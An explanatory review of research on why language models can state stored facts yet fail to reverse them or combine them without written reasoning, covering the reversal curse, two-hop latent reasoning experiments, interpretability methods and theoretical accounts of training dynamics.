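# Stored facts that language models cannot compose or retrieve in reverse

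## What it means for a language model to know a fact

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Training on a large amount of text adjusts the network's numerical parameters, called weights, and because good prediction often depends on facts, the weights come to store many of them. A fact here means a link from one entity to another through a relation, such as (Tom Cruise, mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer). A model may state a fact without error, and so seem to know it, yet be unable to do simple things with it, such as combine it with another fact or retrieve it in reverse.

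In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans made up 693 pairs of facts and taught them to four language models. In one pair, Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay's birthplace is a city called Showing. Researchers call these synthetic facts, and they are useful because the answers can't have been in any model's earlier training data.

If a model has read that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, we can test its knowledge of these facts in four ways. The first question, "Who is Russ's spouse?", only requires the model to state what it has read. The second, "Whose spouse is Hay?", requires the same fact in reverse. The third, "What is the birthplace of Russ's spouse?", is a two-hop question because it requires both facts, and Hay is the bridge entity that connects them. If the model must answer at once, it has to work out the answer without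 writing "Hay" down, which is called latent reasoning. In the fourth test, the model answers the same two-hop question but can write out the steps first, which is called chain of thought.

Language models can answer some of these questions and fail at others, though a person with both sentences in mind would hardly notice that the questions differ. The four models that Balesni and colleagues trained recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer directly. Balesni and colleagues did not test reversal, but Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) had already done so with other invented facts in *The Reversal Curse*. After training on sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time when the question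 followed the order of the sentence and 0.1% of the time when it reversed that order, a failure the paper calls the reversal curse.

Models show the same separation on real facts, though less starkly. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested six open models and collected hundreds of cases for each in which the model answered both single questions correctly but got the two-hop question wrong. The share of such cases is called the compositionality gap. *Composition Collapse* (2026) compared training recipes that produced models indistinguishable on single facts, and found that two of the recipes differed by 47 points on combining facts. The comparison is only correlational, but it means that a model's score on single facts is a poor guide to its score on combining them.

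### Storing a fact and knowing it

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) defines knowing a fact in measurable terms. A model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in a context like the one where the fact probably first appeared in its training. The paper's test gives the model a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the answer, and either lets it continue the passage or adds a question at the end. The model only has to succeed at one of these tasks. A model *knows* a fact only if it passes all four of a set of questions, two in the order of the source text and two in reverse, with different wording within each pair. To pass a question, it must get more than half of its gradable answers right over eight attempts.

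GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts tested, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to know between a quarter and a third of them. Part of the shortfall came from reversed questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. This gap is much smaller than GPT-3's, but these are natural facts, which the training text may well have stated in both orders. The gap disappeared in multiple-choice form, where models did about as well on reversed questions as on direct ones, and often better. Some information about the link is therefore available in both directions, even when the model cannot produce the answer unaided.

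This definition is strict, but it covers only single-hop questions, which a model can answer by recalling one stored fact. A model could know both facts about Russ and Hay by this standard and still fail when it has to combine them without writing out its reasoning.

### From the weights to an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Each run that produces such a prediction is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, the model adds a token to the text, runs another forward pass, and repeats the process.

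Each token enters the pass as a vector, a long list of numbers, and goes up through a stack of layers (28 in GPT-J, 80 in Llama 3 70B). The vector at a given token position after a given layer is a hidden state. Every layer adds two things to it, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write in essentially this form:

h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

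Here h(i, l) is the hidden state at position i after layer l. a(i, l) comes from attention, which gathers information from the previous layer's hidden states at position i and every earlier position. m(i, l) comes from the feed-forward layer (MLP), which works on position i alone. The model makes its prediction from the top layer's hidden state at the last position.

Information moves rightward through the text, because no position can draw on a later one, and upward through the layers, because no layer can draw on a higher one. If the network computes at layer 20 that Russ's spouse is Hay, but the weights that link Hay to Showing are in layer 10, it is too late to use them in that pass. Balesni and colleagues explain that a model can therefore combine two facts without writing the intermediate result only if the first fact is stored in a lower layer than the second. Once the model has written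 "Hay" as a token, the next pass takes it in at the first layer, and every layer can use it.

Where in this machinery is the fact? The usual answer begins with Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters (the transformer is the standard design for language models). Leaving out a constant term, one can write such a layer's output for an input vector x as a sum:

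FF(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … + f(x · kₙ) vₙ

Each k is a key and each v a value. The product x · k measures how well the input matches the key, the function f (typically one that sets negative numbers to zero) turns the match into a weight, and the layer adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an idealised example in which the input activates a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, and a strong connection from there switches on "in San Francisco". This connection runs in one direction, so it doesn't lead from San Francisco back to the bridge.

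The evidence for the key-value picture is decent but messier than the example. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, and annotators inspected the 25 text beginnings that activated each key most. They found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In lower layers the pattern was often just a shared last word, such as "substitutes", while upper layers had keys for topics such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the lower ten layers, a value's top token almost never matched the token that followed its key's top example. In higher layers the match rate reached only 3.5%, though chance would give 0.0004%. A typical input also activated hundreds of memories per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single memory, which suggests that the model does not store each fact in a separate memory.

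Most of those text patterns were not facts. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J recall facts. Given "Beats Music is owned by", the early feed-forward layers add many attributes of the company to the hidden state at the last token of "Beats Music". Information about the ownership relation then reaches the last position of the prompt. Finally, attention extracts the matching attribute, "Apple", from the company's hidden state. They saw this kind of extraction in about 70% of the predictions. They also found that the attention components often stored links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so feed-forward layers are probably not the only store. Feed-forward layers are still the leading candidate, though, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes the editing and probing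 studies as strong evidence that facts are stored there.

### Facts in the prompt and facts from fine-tuning

Models do much better when the user puts the facts in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues note that models easily reverse a fact given this way. Combining facts silently also becomes easier, plausibly because attention can reach both facts directly, without retrieving either from the weights. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), every model combined 100% of two-fact chains from the prompt but only 37–64% from memory. Models are still unreliable on longer chains, even with the facts in the prompt. Kimi, one of the models tested, combined 99% of three-fact chains but only 29% of six-fact chains.

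The divide is less sharp in *Composition Collapse*, where the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 88.9% with all the facts in its prompt, within the 55–100% range for facts from memory. That would mean fetching the facts is not the main difficulty. But the facts in the prompt were invented, while those from memory were real and time-related, so the comparison is a weaker test of this point.

A model learns most of the facts in its weights during pretraining, the long first round of training on general text. Researchers usually add synthetic facts afterwards by fine-tuning, a shorter round on material they choose, and the two kinds of fact may not behave alike. Balesni and colleagues point out that the reversal curse affects both, but their own results on combining facts differ between them. When both facts were fine-tuned, models that had to combine them without writing out any steps did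 no better than chance. When Llama 3 8B was taught only the first fact (a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala) and had to rely on pretraining for the second (who created Scala), it answered about 20% of such questions correctly, again without writing anything out. A model that fails on synthetic facts may therefore not fail on facts from pretraining. Success on real facts is also hard to interpret, because the model may have seen the first and last entities together in its training text and linked them directly, without using the bridge entity.

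### Looking inside the network

An answer alone does not reveal whether the bridge entity ever appeared inside the network. Researchers have several ways of checking.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some property from a model's hidden states, such as the country a person comes from. If it succeeds, the information is present in an easily readable form. The researcher has to supply labelled examples and choose the possible answers beforehand.

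The logit lens needs no extra training. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's own final step to produce a ranking of possible tokens. One can then check whether "Hay" is near the top. The method works poorly in early layers, where the ranking is often gibberish even though the hidden state may carry the information in another form.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu et al., 2024) gets around this by having the model put its hidden state into words. The method copies the state into one position of a second prompt, which is written to make the model describe whatever is at that position. When the method is applied layer by layer to the last token of "Alexander the Great", the model describes Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only later Alexander. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers that process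 the copied state may add knowledge that the state lacked. The method therefore shows that the model can get the information out of that state with some further processing, but not that the state contained all of it.

None of this proves that the network uses the information. Researchers test that by patching, which means copying a hidden state from one place to another and measuring how the answer changes. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, which damaged the prediction. In a third run they kept the noise but restored a single clean hidden state. Over 1,000 facts, restoring the state at the last token of the subject in a middle layer (layer 15) raised the probability of the original answer by an average of 8.7 percentage points, out of the 18.6 that the noise had removed. At that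 position the feed-forward layers mattered far more than attention did. This is some of the best evidence that recall happens there. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that such traces do not indicate which layer to edit to change a fact, so any claim that a fact "is in" layer 15 calls for caution. Biran and colleagues use a variant on two-hop questions, copying a late hidden state back into an earlier layer so that the model has more layers left in which to use the bridge entity.

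### Why the distinction matters

Much thinking about what AI systems can do assumes that stored knowledge is ability that a better prompt or a little fine-tuning would bring out. A large reserve of such ability is called a capability overhang. The assumption holds up fairly well for single facts. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before the answer recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning-oriented models encoded but did not otherwise know. The assumption does less well when models must combine facts without writing out their reasoning. To encourage this skill, Balesni and colleagues trained models on direct, unexplained answers to two-hop questions for 450 of their invented pairs, but the models still did no better than chance on the other 243. The result matters to them for oversight, because if models had to write out their reasoning to combine what they know, people could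 read it and catch a bad plan. However, models can sometimes combine facts without writing, as they did 20% of the time when one fact came from pretraining.

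## The reversal curse and the evidence for it

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also say who the first woman in space was. A language model may not be able to if its training text gave the fact only in that order. Berglund and colleagues called this failure the reversal curse and defined it by the probabilities a model assigns rather than by its test scores.

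Suppose a name n and a description d appear together in the training text, always with the name first. We then give the model the description alone and ask for the name. P(n | d) is the probability that the model assigns to the right name, and P(n′ | d) is the probability that it assigns to some other name, n′, picked at random. The model shows the reversal curse if

P(n | d) ≤ P(n′ | d)

on average over many names. A lower score on reversed questions is not enough. A model that answers 80% of forward questions and 40% of reversed ones has clearly learned something about the link in both directions. Even a score of zero doesn't settle the matter, because training might have made the right name a thousand times more likely while another name stayed ahead of it.

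Logic is one reason to expect that training on "A is B" will raise the probability of "B is A", since the first implies the second when A and B refer to the same thing. But Berglund and colleagues concede that models learn to predict what people write, which need not be what follows logically. Their better argument is that people often vary the order of a sentence, so a collection of text that contains "Tereshkova was the first woman in space" is more likely than other collections to contain "the first woman in space was Tereshkova". A model that had learned this pattern would assign a higher probability to the reversed sentence after training on the original.

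### Invented celebrities

To control what a model had read, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 generate names and descriptions of imaginary celebrities, then paired them at random. Thirty facts always put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"), and thirty always put the description first. Another thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, as a hint to the model that such facts can be reversed. Each fact had 30 wordings for each order it appeared in, which made 3,600 short documents in all. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these documents, then tested it on each fact with ten prompts it had not seen.

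The largest GPT-3 model's scores quoted earlier, 96.7% forward and 0.1% reversed, are for description-first facts. On name-first facts, it scored 50.0% forward and 0.0% reversed. The forward score was lower partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description word for word. Picking one of the thirty names at random would have been correct 3.3% of the time, so the reversed scores were no better than guessing.

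They also ran the probability test on the name-first facts, with four sizes of GPT-3 and three training runs for each. In one run of the largest model, the right name had an average log-probability of −10.47 and a random name −10.28 (closer to zero means more likely). None of the twelve runs showed a statistically significant difference, and in eleven of them the random name had a slightly higher average. Thirty pairs are too few to rule out a tiny gain for the right name, but the test would very likely have detected a link strong enough to produce answers.

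Berglund and colleagues then tried to eliminate the effect. They varied the learning rate and batch size, switched to the open model Llama-7B, and enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents. With the larger dataset, a small GPT-3 trained on facts that gave the description before the name scored 99.9% when tested in that order and 0.0% in reverse. They also tried prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a set of vectors placed before the text. The model learned the fact in the order given, but it completed the reversed sentence no better than one with an unrelated beginning.

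### Celebrities and their parents

The best-known example comes from questions about real people. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It named the parent 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent's name from each pair and asked for a child, it succeeded 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

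The scoring was lenient. Because the question allowed any child, GPT-4 might name a celebrity's sibling, so it was asked ten times and succeeded if it named the celebrity at least once. (The paper also gives a figure of 28%, which may be the average over the ten tries.) The 79% and the 33% also come from different sets of pairs. The reversed test used only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so its forward score on those pairs was 100% by construction.

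This experiment does not meet the strict definition, because a 33% success rate is far above chance and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text put the parent first. Berglund and colleagues suspect this was rare, and they call their conclusions from this experiment tentative. They addressed one alternative explanation, that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals. The first Llama models had no such training, and they too were much better at naming the parent than the child.

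### Instructions given backwards

The third experiment used instructions instead of descriptions. Berglund and colleagues wrote 1,100 pairs of questions and answers, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". They trained one set of Llama models on instructions to answer each question with its paired answer, and another set on the same instructions reworded to put the answer before the question. For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, to show the models how to carry out such an instruction. The researchers tested the models on the other 100 pairs.

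All the models trained with the question before the answer got more than 80% right. Those trained with the answer first stayed below 7%, and further training only made their scores fluctuate. Seven per cent is better than picking at random among the trained answers, but a model can reach that score by choosing an answer that fits the question's topic. The effect is therefore not limited to people's names, and it also appears in how a model uses an instruction from its training.

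### Evidence from pretraining

The models in these experiments learned all the invented facts through fine-tuning on a small dataset, which only weakly resembles how a model learns most of what it knows. At about the same time, two other groups studied the question in pretraining.

An influence function estimates how much adding a given text to the training data would change the probability of a given output, without retraining the model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One of the outputs they studied named Zorald Pfaff as the first President of the invented Republic of Astrobia. Texts influenced this output strongly when they put the office before the name, and consistently less when they put "Zorald Pfaff" first. Deleting the words about the presidency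 from the name-first texts did not change their influence, which therefore apparently came from the name alone and not from its link to the office. They found the same dependence on order in translation from English to Mandarin, where examples with the English first were much more influential than examples with the Mandarin first.

These results are indirect because the method relies on a chain of approximations, and outsiders can't repeat the work because the models are private. But the results concern pretrained models and agree with the experiments on invented celebrities, where the reversed sentence did not help the model find the name.

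In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch so that they would know every sentence in the training data. The text described 100,000 invented people, always giving the name first. A typical entry says that Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, spent her early years in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. Allen-Zhu and Li then gave the models details like these and asked for the name, a task they call inverse search. They trained the models on such questions for half of the people and tested them on the other half.

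Accuracy on reversed questions was close to zero, even when the question listed all six of a person's attributes and asked only for the first name. Giving each person five differently worded biographies, shuffling the sentences and putting the full name at the start of each one made forward questions easy but did not help with reversed ones. Larger models with up to 50 times as much data did no better. Accuracy rose only when Allen-Zhu and Li moved the name later in the biography, so that some of the attributes came before it, but then the question was no longer reversed.

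This is the strongest evidence for the effect, because it avoids both a small dataset and uncertainty about what the model had read before. It measures correct answers rather than probabilities, so it can't show on its own that the right name became no more likely. The GPT-3 runs provide that evidence. The models were also tiny by today's standards, though Allen-Zhu and Li argue that their data are clean enough that larger models are generally unnecessary.

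They also tested GPT-4 as an illustration. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. With the Bible, it got around the problem by writing down the verse's number, subtracting one, and reciting the verse with that number. This works because Bible texts on the internet have verse numbers both before and after each verse, so every step follows an order found in the training data.

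### Where the effect stops

"A is B" and "B is A" are shorthand for a fact and its reversal, but swapping the two ends of a sentence does not always make a fair test. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the test by the relation. If training presents A in relation R to B, the reversed question must use the inverse relation, as "son" is the inverse of "mother" for Tom Cruise and Mary Lee Pfeiffer. A model is right not to produce a reversed statement that the original fact doesn't support. For example, it should not conclude that all dogs are poodles because all poodles are dogs.

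Relations that are not one-to-one cause a related difficulty. A model trained on the statement that an invented woman was born in Paris is not wrong to name someone else when asked who was born there, since thousands of better-known people fit. Comparing her name with a random one still makes sense, because her name should become slightly more likely, but a score that counts only exact answers would be misleading. Berglund and colleagues avoided the problem in their first experiment by giving each invented celebrity a unique description. Some of Allen-Zhu and Li's questions, such as who was born on a certain date, could have several right answers, so the failure with all six attributes is stronger evidence than failure on those questions alone.

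The definition also assumes that the training text gave the fact in only one order. Internet text often gives a well-known fact in both orders, sometimes in neighbouring sentences, and in that case a correct answer to the reversed question is not evidence that the model can reverse the fact. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that the reversal curse still appears after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, under which a few items turn up very often and most turn up rarely. The name Mary Lee Pfeiffer presumably turns up rarely. Some changes to training enable models to answer reversed questions, but Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs that such models store the two directions as separate entries.

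Models can easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the reversal curse is not a general inability to reverse statements. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 three worked examples followed by a statement to reverse. Every size of the model reversed all the name-first statements, and only the smallest made errors on the description-first ones, getting 96.7% right.

Multiple-choice questions further complicate the evidence. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six open chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on facts about the celebrities invented by Berglund and colleagues. They asked each question twice, once requiring a free answer and once offering four options, where random guessing would score about 25%. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the six models.

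| Order in training | Question asks for | Free answer | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Name | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Name | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description first | Description | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

The models showed the reversal curse when they answered freely. On multiple-choice questions, they handled name-first facts equally well in both directions, but did little better than guessing on description-first facts, even when they could answer the same questions without options. Mistral-7B, for example, gave the right name 94.2% of the time without options and 22.3% of the time when choosing from four names.

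Lin and colleagues attribute this odd result to the models' tendency to start from names. They asked the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. When the question gave a description and the options were names, the models still mostly began with one of the names. When asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", one model wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it and chose him, though the composer in its training text was Uriah Hawthorne. Measurements inside two of the models supported this explanation, since names had more effect on the answer than descriptions did in the middle and later layers. If a model works this way, name-first training helps because the model can recall the description that followed each name in the options and compare it with the question. After description-first training, it can't recall the descriptions from the names.

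Training on the description-first facts for 20 passes, instead of the three used in the main experiment, still left multiple-choice scores at the level of guessing. Practice on multiple-choice questions about other invented people improved only the answers about those people.

On this account, a multiple-choice question about a name-first fact isn't really a reversed question, because the options let the model recall the fact in its original direction. Lin and colleagues take good scores on such questions as proof that models can grasp that A and B are the same, and as a sign that the difficulty is in recalling facts backwards. Calderon and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their multiple-choice results. Both groups may be right that the model has more than a one-way string of words. But neither result shows that the model can produce A from B when A is absent from the prompt, which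 is the case that defines the reversal curse.

### Backward recall in people

Berglund and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the reversal curse may be an ordinary feature of memory, since people also recall things unequally in the two directions. We recite the alphabet more slowly backwards, and psychologists have repeatedly found that people recall sequences less well in reverse. Li and Lewandowsky (1995), whom they cite, found that changing the visual and spatial features of the study material affected backward recall but not forward recall, and argued that the two rely on different mechanisms. Other primates often fail to transfer what they have learned in one temporal order to the opposite order.

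The objection is a good one against the Jane Austen test, because hardly anyone who loves *Pride and Prejudice* could supply the sentence before a given one. Allen-Zhu and Li admit that inverse search can be hard for people too, and they added questions on Chinese idioms and poems, which they believe many high-school graduates in China would find easy.

The comparison with human recall is less convincing for the experiment with invented celebrities. Someone who recites a list backwards has to produce many items in an unpractised order, whereas a question about the director of "A Journey Through Time" needs a single link. Reversal also weakens people's recall without eliminating it, while the models in these experiments had no ability in reverse at all. Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in people as stark.

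People were not given the same test, however, and reversal may seem trivial partly because the comparison is unfair. A reader who has just seen the sentence about Tereshkova still has it in mind. This is more like having the fact in the prompt, and models also reverse facts in the prompt easily. A closer match would be to have people memorise thirty invented facts in one order and test them in the reverse order a week later. They would probably do worse in reverse, but a score of zero would be surprising.

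### Models of 2025 and 2026

GPT-3, the first Llama models and the 2023 version of GPT-4 are now outdated. Allen-Zhu and Li tested again in May 2024 and found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 still failed on examples of inverse search. For later models, the best evidence comes from Calderon and colleagues. When answering without reasoning first, all of their 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled fewer facts from reversed questions than from direct ones. Reasoning first helped the models most on the questions they did worst on. It raised GPT-5's score by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

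The small gap does not prove progress since GPT-3. GPT-5 may have been trained on many of these facts in both orders. The reversed questions also contain extra hints, because Calderon and colleagues had to make sure that each had only one right answer. For example, many films have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the reversed question about one of them adds that Paola Cortellesi directed it, and a model might find the film from its director alone. Calderon and colleagues also count how often a model answers correctly, and do not compare the right answer's probability with that of a random answer.

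*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) returns to the invented celebrities, where such help is not available. It describes a model trained to write out its reasoning. The model can propose a name, recall the description that goes with it, and check whether the two match. This improved its answers to reversed questions, but the model still did worse than one with the facts in its prompt, and the paper calls strict reversal from memory "a persistent challenge".

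A strict test on a frontier model would have to teach it new facts in one order, ask for them in the reverse order, and compare the probabilities it gives to correct and random names, with and without written reasoning. No such test appears to have been published for a frontier model from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the reversal curse in these models is not established.

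## Why training stores one direction, and what adds the other

A language model learns by gradient descent. The training procedure measures the error in the model's prediction of the next token, calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect that error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. A weight that had no influence on the prediction doesn't change. This explains much of the reversal curse, as we can see in a model small enough to work through by hand.

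### One training step with four tokens

Suppose the only tokens are A, B, C and D, and the whole model is a table W with a row for each current token and a column for each possible next token. The entry W[s, t] is the model's score for "t follows s". The usual softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

P(t | s) = exp(W[s, t]) / (exp(W[s, A]) + exp(W[s, B]) + exp(W[s, C]) + exp(W[s, D]))

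If every entry starts at zero, each token has a probability of 25% whatever came before it. We now train the model on the sequence "A B". The error to reduce, called the loss, is −log P(B | A), which we can write out as

L = −W[A, B] + log(exp(W[A, A]) + exp(W[A, B]) + exp(W[A, C]) + exp(W[A, D]))

Only the four entries in row A appear in this expression. The slope of the loss with respect to W[A, B] is P(B | A) − 1, or −0.75. For each of the other entries in row A, the slope is that token's probability, 0.25. For the twelve entries in the other rows, it is zero. Gradient descent subtracts the slope, multiplied by a step size, from each entry. With a step size of 1, the table becomes:

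| Current token | Next: A | Next: B | Next: C | Next: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of B after A has risen from 25% to 47.5%. The probability of A after B is still 25%, because it depends on W[B, A], which has not changed. Further steps raise P(B | A) towards 100% without changing row B.

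Showing the model that other pairs are reversible would not help, because training on both "C D" and "D C" changes rows C and D but leaves row B at zero. Such examples did not help GPT-3 in Berglund and colleagues' experiment either.

Unlike a table, a real network uses the same weights for many facts, so a training step that teaches it "A B" might also change the score it gives to A after B.

### What Zhu and colleagues prove

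In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024), Zhu, Huang and colleagues prove that training in one direction hardly changes the reverse score in two simple models. In the first, every token has a fixed random vector, and the score for "y follows x" is x · Θy, where Θ is a square matrix of weights that training adjusts. If each vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, Θ is the table above. With other vectors, a training step on "x y" changes the reverse score by an amount proportional to the overlap x · y. Random vectors with many entries are almost at right angles, so the overlap and the resulting change are close to zero.

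The training data contain many pairs in both orders and one pair in a single order. Zhu and colleagues compare the training loss with the loss on the missing order, and show that with high probability, throughout training,

(reverse loss now ÷ reverse loss at the start) ≥ (training loss now ÷ training loss at the start)^ε

Here ε can be as small as we like if the vectors are long enough. If ε is 0.01, training that cuts the training loss to a thousandth of its starting value still leaves the reverse loss at 93% or more of its starting value. The result also holds when training starts from a pretrained model, as long as that model's initial probabilities for the new pairs are close to chance.

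The second model is a one-layer transformer that learns three-token sentences such as "A → B" and "B ← A", in which the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse. When the model trains on a pair in only one order, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 in that order, but in the reverse order it never exceeds 1/M, the chance of guessing correctly at random from a vocabulary of M tokens.

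This proof makes the strong simplification that the model's prediction depends only on the entity, not on the arrow. Such a model could never learn a rule about inverse relations, so its failure doesn't show that a fuller model would fail too. To test a fuller model, Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one. Over ten runs, it learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than a uniform guess on the missing directions. Its scores for one entity given another were close to zero in the untrained directions, as in row B of the table.

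The same argument applies to combining facts. In the one-layer model, training on "A → B" and "B → C" does not raise the probability of C given A, because neither sentence trains the model's score for C after A.

A loss function that treated both orders alike would avoid the asymmetry, but Zhu and colleagues point out that a model trained that way on "John is tall" might also learn to write "tall is John". A model needs some of the asymmetry to produce grammatical sentences.

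### The order in which a model predicts

Zhu and colleagues describe what happens to the weights. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, start instead from what the model has to predict. The probability that A and B occur together can be split into factors in two ways:

P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

The products P(A)P(B | A) and P(B)P(A | B) are equal by the rules of probability, but left-to-right training on text where A comes first fits only the former. A network can match P(A) and P(B | A) perfectly and still give a value for P(A | B) that is inconsistent with them. Kitouni and colleagues call this the factorization curse. A text of D tokens can be predicted in D! orders (about 3.6 million for ten tokens), and ordinary training uses one. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) had already attributed the reversal curse partly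 to the training objective.

In principle, one could work out A from B using only the forward direction, by multiplying P(A) by P(B | A) for every possible A and picking the A with the largest product. A model that writes out its reasoning can do something like this for a few candidates, but left-to-right training doesn't teach the network to run such a search inside a single forward pass.

On both accounts, the model lacks the reverse direction because it was never trained to predict A from B, which suggests that adding such training would supply it.

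### Names and the concepts behind them

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, disagree that left-to-right prediction is enough to cause the failure. They trained ordinary GPT-2-style transformers on invented facts, but represented each entity and relation with its own single vector instead of a name made of tokens. The facts used six pairs of inverse relations and two sets of entities. The models saw every fact about the first set in both directions, and each fact about the second set in only one direction, picked at random.

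Wang and Sun tested the models on the missing directions and scored the answers by mean reciprocal rank. Each question counts 1 if the model ranks the right answer first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and the final score is the average. With 2,500 entities in the first set, the models scored between 0.81 and 0.89. With 100,000, they scored between 0.86 and 0.98. Wang and Sun report each model's best test score from any point in training, which slightly inflates the results, but a model that guessed among thousands of entities would score close to zero.

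Then they gave the entities names. Each name had two tokens, like a first name and a surname, and ten entities shared each token. The same kind of transformer, trained to predict the names, now got 0.0% of the reversed questions right, however many layers it had.

This can be reconciled with the proofs of Zhu and colleagues. In their data, the second entity of a one-way pair never starts a training sentence, so the model learns nothing about what follows it. Wang and Sun's entities appeared in facts under several relations, and because the directions were random, most entities were the subject of some facts and the object of others. Their model could therefore learn a vector for each entity that worked in both roles, and learn from the first set how a relation and its inverse are connected. This is probably why it succeeded, though neither paper tests the explanation.

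Wang and Sun treat the failure as a case of what cognitive scientists call the binding problem, the question of how a network joins scattered pieces of information into one concept. They propose two faults, the first of which is inconsistency. When a model reads "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone", it forms a representation of Tom Smith in its lower layers, from his name, and a representation of Mary Stone in its upper layers, where it prepares to output hers. A later question that begins with "Mary Stone" produces a representation of her in the lower layers. If the model does not treat these two representations of her as the same person, it cannot use what it learned about her as an answer when she is the subject of a question.

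The second fault, entanglement, arises because the model can't change its representation of one person without disturbing others. Suppose that the names of two people, a and b, activate the hidden units of a feed-forward layer in patterns α and β. Let gₐ and g_b be the gradients for their representations, so that −gₐ is the direction in which training ought to move a. In a simplified layer, a training step that involves both people moves a by

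Δa = −η‖α‖² gₐ − η(α · β) g_b

where η is the step size. The second term is interference from b. It grows with the overlap between the two activation patterns, and people with similar names will tend to have more of it.

To test the first proposal, Wang and Sun trained models to predict a concept's internal vector instead of its name, using a design called the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). The same lower layers produced a person's vector whether that person was the subject or the answer. These models could answer reversed questions, often well, but they did worse as layers were added. When twenty entities shared each part of a name, the deeper models scored near zero, as one would expect if entanglement builds up from layer to layer.

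Making the network wider helped only slightly. Replacing part of it with a memory layer, which in effect gives each distinct name its own entry, helped a great deal. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the wider network had almost as many parameters in that part (61.1 million against 61.4 million). But an ordinary transformer with only a memory layer added still could not reverse any facts, so the interference mattered only once the first fault had been fixed.

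They also argue that reversal matters beyond trivia. Suppose a model has stored "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z". Adding the two numbers gives it, in effect, "8 equals Z", but to use the result in another sum it needs "Z equals 8". On such problems with up to about 6,500 facts, their redesigned model did better than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had all the facts in their prompts. However, only the redesigned model was built and trained for the task.

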